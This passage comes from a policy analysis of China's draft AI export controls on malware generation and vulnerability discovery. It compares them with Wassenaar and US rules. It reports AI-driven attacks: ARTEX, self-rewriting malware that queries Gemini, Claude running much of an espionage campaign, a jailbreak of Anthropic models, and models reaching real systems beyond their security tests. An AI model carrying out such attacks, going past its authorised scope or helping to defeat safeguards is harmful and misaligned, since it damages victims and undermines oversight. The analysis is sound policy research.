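Alternatively, the company could keep the tool on servers in China and let the bank use it through a website. MOFCOM said that its controls on exporting large-model technology would not cover access through apps, websites, online software services or APIs (interfaces through which a customer's software calls a model). However, it said this only about companies using *restricted* large models. It did not say whether the same would apply to prohibited technologies, or to tools that don't use a large model.

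The ministry's general test for AI companies going abroad is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. If officials applied the same test to prohibited technology, the ban would not cover the hosted tool, because the generator stays in China and only the malware leaves. Read literally, the exemption for products made with listed technologies might also cover the malware, since it is a product of malware-generating technology. The tool's owner could then sell malware to foreign customers despite being banned from exporting the generator.

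Officials surely don't intend this, and the Criminal Law would catch many such sales. Officials may also refuse to read the rules so literally. 刘 and colleagues, writing six months before the draft, found that regulators were increasingly focusing on the substance of AI technology transfers rather than on changes of ownership. Still, it would be safer for the final catalogue to say that the ban covers hosted services and their output than to rely on officials' good sense.

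### A general coding model

A model that helps people write ordinary software can often write malware too, even if nobody built it for that. The malicious-code entry could cover every model that can write malware, or only technology whose purpose is to make it.

The purpose reading is much more plausible. Almost any strong coding model can produce some malicious code, so the ability reading would ban exports by much of China's AI industry. This would contradict MOFCOM's statement that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. It would also make the licence for the largest models nearly pointless, since most of them would fall under the ban.

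The name of the malicious-code entry does not include a purpose test. The drafters knew how to write one, since according to 荣 the ban on agents applies to those "specially or mainly" for sensitive settings. A cautious company could reasonably ask the ministries to add similar wording to the malicious-code entry.

Purpose can be hard to establish, though. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities advanced faster than it expected during post-training, which refines a finished base model. On the purpose reading, a developer that discovers such skills by accident has not made malicious-code technology. If it then trained the model further on malware samples and sold it as an attack tool, it clearly would have. An intermediate case is a developer that notices the skill, keeps it and advertises it to security companies. It is unclear from the entry's name and MOFCOM's answers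 how that developer's model would be treated.

A general model outside the ban could still need a licence as a large model, but the thresholds in that entry are mostly unrelated to malware. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, has 744 billion parameters, well under the 2 trillion threshold. Yet Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed about as well as Mythos on targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 could still qualify through its training computation or its ranking, but Token Runner explains that the ranking uses mainstream public evaluations, which mostly measure general ability. Z.ai has also published the model's weights, so the exclusion for public technology would apply even if it met one of the thresholds.

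If the malicious-code entry covers only technology whose purpose is malicious, the ban is workable but leaves a considerable gap. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a complete malware framework that a single developer built with a commercial AI coding tool. Under this reading, the entry would not have stopped a Chinese company from exporting that coding tool if the company had made it.

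### A finished vulnerability scanner

The draft may not cover many vulnerability scanners, the most ordinary of these products. The entry's term, 漏洞挖掘, normally means finding unknown flaws, while scanning a system for known ones is usually called 漏洞扫描. On that reading, a scanner that compares a company's software with a public list of flaws would fall outside the entry, even if AI helped to write its reports. A scanner that uses AI to find new flaws is harder to classify.

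The exemption for products seems to allow a company to sell its scanner abroad. According to 荣, a company could sell a commercial video game abroad, but the draft would restrict the real-time decision-making technology behind it. By analogy, a company could sell copies of its scanner but would need a licence to hand over the source code or teach a foreign partner how to build one.

The distinction between exporting a product and exporting the technology behind it works better for solar panels than for software. A solar panel doesn't contain the process used to make it, but an AI scanner uses the listed technology every time it runs. If the licence is required because attackers could use that technology to find flaws, a finished copy would help them almost as much as the source code, and perhaps more, since they wouldn't have to build anything.

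However, MOFCOM's spokesperson also said that the controls cover deploying restricted AI technology locally overseas. A scanner that a customer in Jakarta installs on its own servers, with the AI model inside, fits that description but is also a finished product, and the spokesperson did not say which rule takes precedence. The spokesperson exempted "lightweight" deployment of restricted large models on local devices, which might cover a small scanner, but did not define "lightweight". A cautious seller could run the scanner as an online service from China, because the ministry's position is clearest for that case, at least if the scanner uses a restricted large model.

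The main text of Announcement No. 48 doesn't repeat the spokesperson's general exemption for products, and the ministries have written products into the catalogue before. In the 2020 revision, the ban on map-making technology covered the map images themselves, and the ban on technology for sending satellite data covered encryption software and hardware. If the control points for vulnerability discovery mention software in the same way, they would probably override the spokesperson's exemption.

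The 2021 vulnerability rules would also apply if the company sold the scanner as an online service from China. If its staff in China find an unpublished flaw in another company's product while scanning for a foreign customer, they are allowed to tell the product's provider but not the customer. The rules were not written for a scanner that finds the flaw and adds it to the customer's report automatically. On a strict reading, the company would be passing an unpublished flaw abroad, so it would have to withhold the most valuable part of the report until the flaw became public.

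## Evidence on AI-written malware and AI-run attacks

MOFCOM cited no incident in support of its ban, but it could have cited a large one involving ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that criminals and state hackers had been using since August. The tool's developer took its code offline on 8 October 2026, eight days before the announcement. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the press has identified the developer as a Chinese security engineer.

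The ministry's case depends on four claims: AI can write and alter malicious code, it can act with little human direction, it threatens infrastructure and government systems, and non-state actors can get hold of it. The uses of AI reported in real attacks are often less impressive than what models can do in laboratory tests, where the testers choose the conditions.

### Writing and altering malicious code

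Attackers have used AI-written malware. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes a fully AI-generated program that an intruder used against a honeypot, a decoy system that the security company Darktrace runs to attract attacks.

Huntress, another security company, found a more ordinary example in a break-in on 3 June 2026. The attacker used an AI-written script to map the victim's network and present the results in a styled web page, according to Huntress (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* adds that the script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which Huntress took as a sign of a long exchange with a chatbot. In *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, Huntress had already judged that AI made attacks faster and noisier but "more commodity than novel", and that good basic defences still caught them.

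The security company Arctic Wolf found AI-written malware that couldn't run because the AI had made parts of it up, and took this as a sign that attackers were learning by trial and error. But researchers often recognise AI-written code by sloppy traces like these, so their samples probably overrepresent clumsy authors. VoidLink, a malware framework that one developer built with AI, shows that a skilled person can do much better.

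There is much less evidence that AI *alters* malware in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the closest match to the ministry's example, a program called PROMPTFLUX. Its developer designed it to request new versions of its code from Google's Gemini model so that it could get past antivirus signatures. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. However, the developer had disabled the self-updating function in the program Google examined, which couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Google classed it as experimental.

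The same report lists five malware families with new AI features. Attackers had used three in real operations, but Google didn't describe any of those three as using AI to rewrite itself. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, queried a language model for commands to collect documents and system information. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. Google says in its summary that attackers are deploying tools that change their behaviour while running. This is true of PROMPTSTEAL, but a quick reader could easily conclude that self-rewriting malware was already in use.

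The next update from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), mainly reported that AI was making attackers more productive, including at developing malware. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the security company CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that attackers most commonly used AI to create things such as commands and payloads, the parts of an attack that do the damage.

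Models probably have the skill to disguise malware. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model 22 narrow tasks in attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection. It solved 20 of them at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But attackers may have little need for AI to disguise malware, since older programs can already do it. Malware that depends on a company's online model is also vulnerable because the company can cut it off, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX.

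### Acting with little human direction

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that its Claude model was largely running. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

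Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's government usually responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes all hacking and that its accusers lack proof. Anthropic published little of the technical evidence for its attribution, so outsiders can't easily check it. But Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, so it could estimate how much the AI did without knowing who they were.

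The campaign is weaker evidence for a ban on exporting malicious-code technology, because the attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools and wrote little new malware. An AI system can run a serious attack without generating or mutating any malicious code.

ARTEX let almost anyone work this way. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the attack with very little further help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI describes ARTEX mainly as a tool for automating break-ins, so it too fits the ministry's premise about autonomy better than its premise about mutation.

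AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own has grown quickly in laboratory tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, measures how far models can get through simulated networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to the AI news site The Decoder. A later version of Mythos did better and also completed an attack on an industrial-control network, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

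By December, models were passing harder tests than these. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title compromised it in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
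| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy test took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

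Safeguards hinder a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account, but they would do little to stop someone who had stolen the model or was using an equally capable open one. The missing security team seems more important. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that current AI hacking tools are noisy and easy to detect, so alert defenders might have stopped some of those 12 runs. But the FBI warns that ARTEX attacks can be over before defenders organise a response.

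Irregular's tests on real software and hardware gave a less lopsided result. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges (up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 30% of the medium ones (up from 15%) and 39% of the hard ones (up from 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The evidence closest to the ministry's worry about human control comes from accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The models went beyond the tests without a criminal directing them. But the developers were all American, and the problem was with testing, not exports.

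### Infrastructure and government systems

Attackers have used AI against government systems several times. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026, six days after MOFCOM's announcement, and later called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites a POLITICO report that the tool was ARTEX. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took services offline to protect them. Investigators found no sign of a broad breach of staff data. MOFCOM probably did not have payroll systems in mind when it referred to "core government systems", but the disruption was still serious.

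The American cases sound more serious. In late November the *New York Times* and the trade outlet NextGov reported allegations that attackers had used ARTEX against the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the agency that analyses satellite images. On 6 December, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relayed another *New York Times* report, in which officials tied ARTEX and China-linked hackers to breaches at the CIA and the FBI. These accounts rest largely on what officials told journalists, so the details may well change.

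Public evidence shows that attackers have targeted infrastructure sectors, but not that they have shut anything down. The FBI lists energy, healthcare, telecommunications, financial services and defence among the sectors that ARTEX users have targeted. Several of these are also in China's legal definition of critical information infrastructure. But an attack on an energy company may reach only its email, and the FBI's main examples concern stolen personal data and access to customers' systems. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, forecasts that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Cooling Tower result makes that forecast believable, since industrial-control systems run facilities such as power plants and waterworks.

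In September Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI is making old attacks easier to carry out and more thorough. This is a real danger, but a government can do a lot at home to reduce it.

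None of these incidents involved a Chinese victim, so the ministry's claim about threats to China's own networks lacks a public example. The absence may have more to do with the investigators, who are mostly American and European, than with the attackers' choice of targets.

### Criminals and states

MOFCOM was right that non-state actors can get this technology. The FBI says the AI tool ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In one campaign, financially motivated attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators in Japan found ARTEX on servers attackers had used to target companies, and that eight firms disclosed breaches.

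Criminals can also buy AI tools. In 2025 Google's analysts found a maturing underground market for them, with subscriptions and ad-supported free versions like those of ordinary software. Sellers offered to generate or improve malware, though almost every notable product also advertised help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. AI may help the average criminal most with phishing, which the draft's malicious-code entry does not address.

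The best models are mostly closed, but open ones are close behind. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that the gap had narrowed to about four months by 2026, and that safeguards such as monitoring and user limits don't reliably carry over to open models. AISI warned that the gap might widen again, because it had measured the gap before Mythos brought a jump in ability. But China's GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, has since come close to Mythos in Anthropic's exploit tests.

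State groups appear in the recorded cases at least as often as criminals, and usually in the more ambitious operations. The Russian state group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. A China-linked group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX to attack hundreds of organisations through the software company ConnectWise, according to Arghire (2026) in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*. The FBI says the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft reported on 25 November that two more Chinese state-backed groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, had adopted ARTEX, and that North Korean groups were also using it (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*).

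MOFCOM's silence about state attackers is harder to defend because much of the strongest evidence concerns governments, including China's. An export ban can't do much to stop Chinese state hackers, who don't need to import Chinese technology.

### Technology from China

Some of these attacks used Chinese technology, though the AI in the campaign that Anthropic detected was American. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state group used against Ukraine, got its commands from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder through the American platform Hugging Face. ARTEX works with many models, including American ones, but the FBI says Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts have examined. DeepSeek's Flash models lead by a wide margin because they are capable and cheap and show few safeguards. Arctic Wolf also found traces of DeepSeek in the AI-written malware it studied.

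These cases support the ministry's general worry more than its proposed ban. Alibaba and DeepSeek make general-purpose models rather than malware generators, and attackers used what was already public or available online. The draft would not restrict most of what they used.

ARTEX is the case where a Chinese export control might have made a difference. Its developer published it on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, in July 2026. If the new catalogue had been in force and covered the tool, that first release could have been an illegal export. It is far from certain that the malicious-code entry would cover ARTEX, because the tool mainly automates break-ins and its developer said it was for authorised security testing. An entry on agents or vulnerability discovery might fit better.

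ARTEX is unlikely to have prompted the AI controls as a whole, since regulators were already consulting companies in July, before the first known attacks with the tool. The ministry may still have had ARTEX in mind when it chose malicious code as its main example in October. If so, it had good reasons not to mention the tool, which is Chinese and was reportedly being used by Chinese state hackers.

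A control would also have had to work before ARTEX was first released. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it after the developer had withdrawn it. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher. If a Chinese company sells the commercial version, ARTEX PRO, the new rules might restrict future sales abroad, but they can't recall the free copies.

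## How other governments control intrusion software and AI models

MOFCOM's spokesperson defended the draft partly by saying that China had drawn on "common international practice" (国际通行做法). MOFCOM gave no examples. The closest precedent for the malicious-code entry is a set of controls on hacking tools that dozens of governments agreed to in 2013. The main precedents for AI models are a US rule that was never enforced and a US order that lasted 18 days.

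### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States, Russia and most EU members, to control exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. The members agree on common lists, and each decides under its own law which exports to license. China has not joined, so it had no part in writing the lists and has no duty to follow them.

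In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software". Britain had proposed them after researchers found that repressive governments had European spyware. To meet the definition, software must be designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run outside instructions. The first requirement is close to what MOFCOM calls mutation.

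The controls cover systems for generating, directing or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In The Hill, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped negotiate later changes to the text, described these systems as "command and delivery platforms". The American version works the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers it, confirms in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that exploits aren't covered, although separate rules on military goods may apply.

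MOFCOM's exemption for products might also leave malware itself uncontrolled, though probably by accident. The Wassenaar members deliberately left it uncontrolled, which lets antivirus companies exchange samples without a licence.

### Why security researchers objected

In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to bring the controls into American law. The rule would have required a licence for exports to almost every destination. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools that could exploit unknown flaws or hide an intruder's presence on a computer.

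Security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition of intrusion software also covered legitimate products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Some protective software hooks into a system and changes its code, much as an intruder would. The control on technology would also have covered exploits that researchers write to prove a flaw is real. On that interpretation, Metasploit, a common kit for testing networks, would have needed an export licence, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

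The threat to vulnerability disclosure was probably more serious. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, or the software's maker may not take the report seriously. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher would then have to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed unpatched. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised a similar worry about botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Investigators in different countries need to share the tools that control a botnet in order to shut it down.

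The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, and the US government took the problem back to the other Wassenaar members. Industry groups wanted them to rewrite the controls so that they reached "only their intended targets", as BSA (2017), a software trade association, put it. In December 2017 the members agreed to two exemptions:

- **Vulnerability disclosure** means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.
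- **Cyber incident response** means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

CyberScoop reported Moussouris's view that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to sell or share their tools abroad, but this slightly overstates the exemptions. They cover technology, which can include source code, but not finished attack platforms, which are controlled under a separate entry. A company selling such a platform still needs a licence unless its own country's law provides an exception.

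### American and European rules today

The United States did not adopt the controls until October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them in *Information Security Controls* (2021) by citing the risk that buyers could use the tools for surveillance, espionage or network disruption. It finalised the rule in May 2022 after public comments.

American exporters often don't need a licence because the rule has a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The conditions are stricter for nearly 40 countries, including China, according to Law360 (2022), and strictest for government customers in those countries. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

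An American company could normally supply an attack-simulation tool to a bank in Singapore without an export licence, because banks are among the exception's favoured customers. It could even supply a bank in Shanghai without one, provided the bank didn't count as a government end user. Under MOFCOM's draft, a Chinese company might be unable to export the same tool to anyone.

The United States and China also treat publication differently. American export controls generally don't apply to published software, so an American developer could probably have put a tool like ARTEX on GitHub without a licence. MOFCOM treats a new open-source release as an export. It offers automatic licensing for open-sourcing AI technology, but presumably not for technology on the prohibited list.

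EU countries have controlled the same items since the end of 2014, now under the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. Exporters need a licence from national authorities unless one of the 2017 exemptions applies. Authorities can also require a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that buyers may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The EU rules are therefore partly meant to protect people abroad from their own governments, an aim that MOFCOM did not mention.

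### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American export control on AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Chinese draft's large-model entry. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights to most destinations without a licence.

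The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The second exemption makes sense, because restricting a model does little good if anyone can download a better one. MOFCOM would also exclude technology that is already public. It promises only to remove outdated entries from the catalogue over time for closed technology that others have overtaken.

The Bureau's reasons were similar to MOFCOM's. It warned that "malicious actors" could use advanced models for powerful cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and mass surveillance. But it also wanted to preserve America's lead in AI, which it treated as a matter of national security.

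Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main part of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still on the books a year later, though news reports often say the administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Department of Commerce formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The new rule removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

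The claim that major economies control AI exports is much more accurate for chips than for models. When MOFCOM appealed to international practice in October, the American rule on model weights was formally in place but not enforced, and it was removed a month later. The EU's common control list, as updated in late 2025, covers some advanced computing chips but has no entry for model weights.

### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

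The second American precedent is closer to MOFCOM's concerns because it was about hacking. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg (2026) published the wording. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States as well. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

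Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised the concern and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously.

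Accounts of the jailbreak differ. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing public reports, describes a way to unlock the models' full ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much milder method, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

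Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence with the order. Four members of Congress asked for the factual basis and any technical evaluations, and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). MOFCOM gave no evidence for its ban either, but it consulted companies beforehand and published a draft for comment.

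On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to tell from these explanations what had changed in the models.

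The order's legal basis was also weak. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who types a question into a model never receives its weights or source code, so calling this an export is "a considerable stretch". The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

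### How the Chinese draft compares

| Control | Object | Ban or licence | Defensive research | Security reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intrusion-software rule | Attack platforms and technology for developing intrusion software | Licence, with a broad exception | Technology exempt for disclosure and incident response | Surveillance, espionage, disruption |
| EU intrusion-software rule | The same, plus some unlisted surveillance tools | Licence | The same exemptions | Security and human rights |
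| US model-weights rule, 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | Licence | No specific exemption | Cyberattacks, weapons, surveillance |
| US order, June 2026 | Two named models, including remote use | Licence | Approved organisations only, from 26 June | Foreign military intelligence |
| Chinese malicious-code entry | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban | None announced | Attacks on sensitive systems by non-state actors |
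| Chinese vulnerability entry | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Licence | None announced | None given for this entry |

MOFCOM is right that international practice supports its basic decision to control malware generators. The Wassenaar entries cover systems for the "generation" of intrusion software, and the Chinese entry's name uses the equivalent word. The Chinese entry is narrower in one respect, because it covers only AI-driven technology, while the Wassenaar controls also apply to older malware-building kits that use no AI.

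The Wassenaar text covers software "specially designed or modified" for generating, directing or delivering intrusion software, so a general coding model that can write good malware should normally fall outside it. The name of the Chinese entry leaves unclear whether such a model would be covered. MOFCOM could clarify this by adopting the Wassenaar test in the final catalogue.

Other governments' controls offer weaker support for the licence on vulnerability discovery. The Wassenaar controls may cover technology for turning flaws into exploits, but they have no separate entry for finding flaws. The June order against Anthropic is a closer match, especially if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, but it lasted 18 days and applied to one company, so it is weak evidence of common practice.

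An outright ban goes further than any of these foreign rules. Even the 2015 American draft, with its presumption of denial, let officials approve unusual cases. The June order worked like a ban for two weeks, but legally it was a licence requirement, and Lutnick loosened it by naming approved users. The Missile Technology Control Regime, another agreement that China has not joined, is a better precedent for MOFCOM. Its members have undertaken not to export production facilities for the most capable class of missiles. MOFCOM could defend a ban on similar grounds, but it would have to argue that malware generators are as dangerous as missile factories.

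The lack of an exemption for defenders is the draft's biggest departure from foreign practice, and the easiest to fix. Researchers in China are already allowed to report an unpublished flaw to a foreign software maker, but under the new entry they could need a licence to explain the AI method that found it. MOFCOM offers simplified licensing for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards, but has not mentioned disclosure or incident response. It could copy the two Wassenaar exemptions almost word for word, which would help China avoid the problems the United States had in 2015 without them.

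The United States and China also worry about different attackers. American rules are strictest for foreign governments, and the June order was explicitly about military intelligence, while MOFCOM named non-state actors and malicious entities. This difference matters less for malicious-code technology, because a ban on all exports would keep it from foreign governments too. It matters more for vulnerability discovery, where licensing officials will have to decide which buyers are dangerous.

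In other ways the Chinese draft is less strict than American rules. The United States can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, while the Chinese catalogue covers only transfers from inside China to abroad. American rules also still apply to many goods and technologies when a foreign buyer passes them on to another country. The catalogue has no such rule, so a foreign company that lawfully received Chinese vulnerability-discovery technology could apparently resell it without asking MOFCOM, unless its contract or licence said otherwise.

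China and the United States are moving apart on remote use. MOFCOM's exemption for API access to restricted large models is close to the traditional American position on software. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department narrowed that position for computing power by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The department's reasons included cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption. If MOFCOM is equally worried about AI-enabled attacks, it will have to explain why foreigners may use a powerful Chinese model over the internet but need a licence to install it.

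## Whether the rest of the draft fits the security reason

MOFCOM gave one security reason for all 23 AI technologies in the draft and illustrated it with malicious code. Most of the other 22 have little to do with malware. They could belong in a security measure if exporting them would help attackers indirectly or reveal sensitive state data. But the ministries may simply want to keep valuable technology in China, which is a normal aim for a trade ministry, though not one the spokesperson gave for AI.

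The table covers the main groups, with thresholds from Token Runner and 荣. The last column gives the aim that seems to best explain each entry.

| Technology | Treatment | Threshold | Likeliest aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service (266501J) | Prohibited | None | Protecting state data |
| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | None | Protecting state data |
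| Agents specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The level for advanced agents | Preventing attacks and protecting state data |
| The largest or most capable models (266504X) | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten | Keeping a technical lead, and partly preventing attacks |
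| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | Several alternatives, such as 20-step plans, 60 agents working at once or 200 tools | Keeping a technical lead |
| AI chip design (266506X) | Restricted | 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging | Protecting domestic industry |
| Large computing clusters (266507X) | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards | Keeping a technical lead |

### State data and sensitive agents

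China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data, one tier lower, is data whose leak or misuse could endanger, for example, national security or public health. The controls on models trained on either kind of data apply regardless of the model's size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster.

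Controlling the model as well as the data makes sense because language models memorise some of their training text, and users can sometimes get them to repeat it. A foreign buyer with the weights could keep trying to extract it in private. Few governments would let a company export a model trained on unpublished plans of the power grid.

However, MOFCOM didn't give this reason, and the spokesperson's answer on AI security doesn't mention state data. A core-data model is dangerous because of what it might reveal, which is a different risk from the damage malicious code does to a target.

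The data entries also have gaps. MOFCOM would let foreigners use restricted models online, and that seems to include models trained on important data. Online users can also extract memorised text by asking the model questions, although the provider can watch for this and block it. Read literally, the ban on core-data models covers only those that companies offer as a service after training. A company could therefore train such a model and send the weights abroad without ever launching a service, which the ministries can't have meant to allow.

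The ban on agents for sensitive settings fits the spokesperson's argument more closely. An agent that helps to run a Chinese power grid contains a lot of knowledge about how the grid works, and a hostile buyer could study it to plan an attack. The same technology would need only a licence if it were mainly used in other settings. According to Yuyuan Tantian, how strictly officials treat an agent depends on where it works and for whom.

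That principle is sensible but could be awkward to apply. China's legal definition of critical information infrastructure covers systems in China, so an agent built for a Malaysian port would probably fall outside the ban. A company that built the agent for Chinese ports and then adapted it for Malaysia would find it harder to show that its technology wasn't "mainly" for Chinese infrastructure.

### Advanced agents

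An agent that isn't for a sensitive setting needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests, according to 荣:

- **Planning:** it can break a job into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy, and complete 90% of them.
- **Teamwork:** at least 60 agents can work at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time.
- **Tools:** it can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and combining three or more with 90% success.

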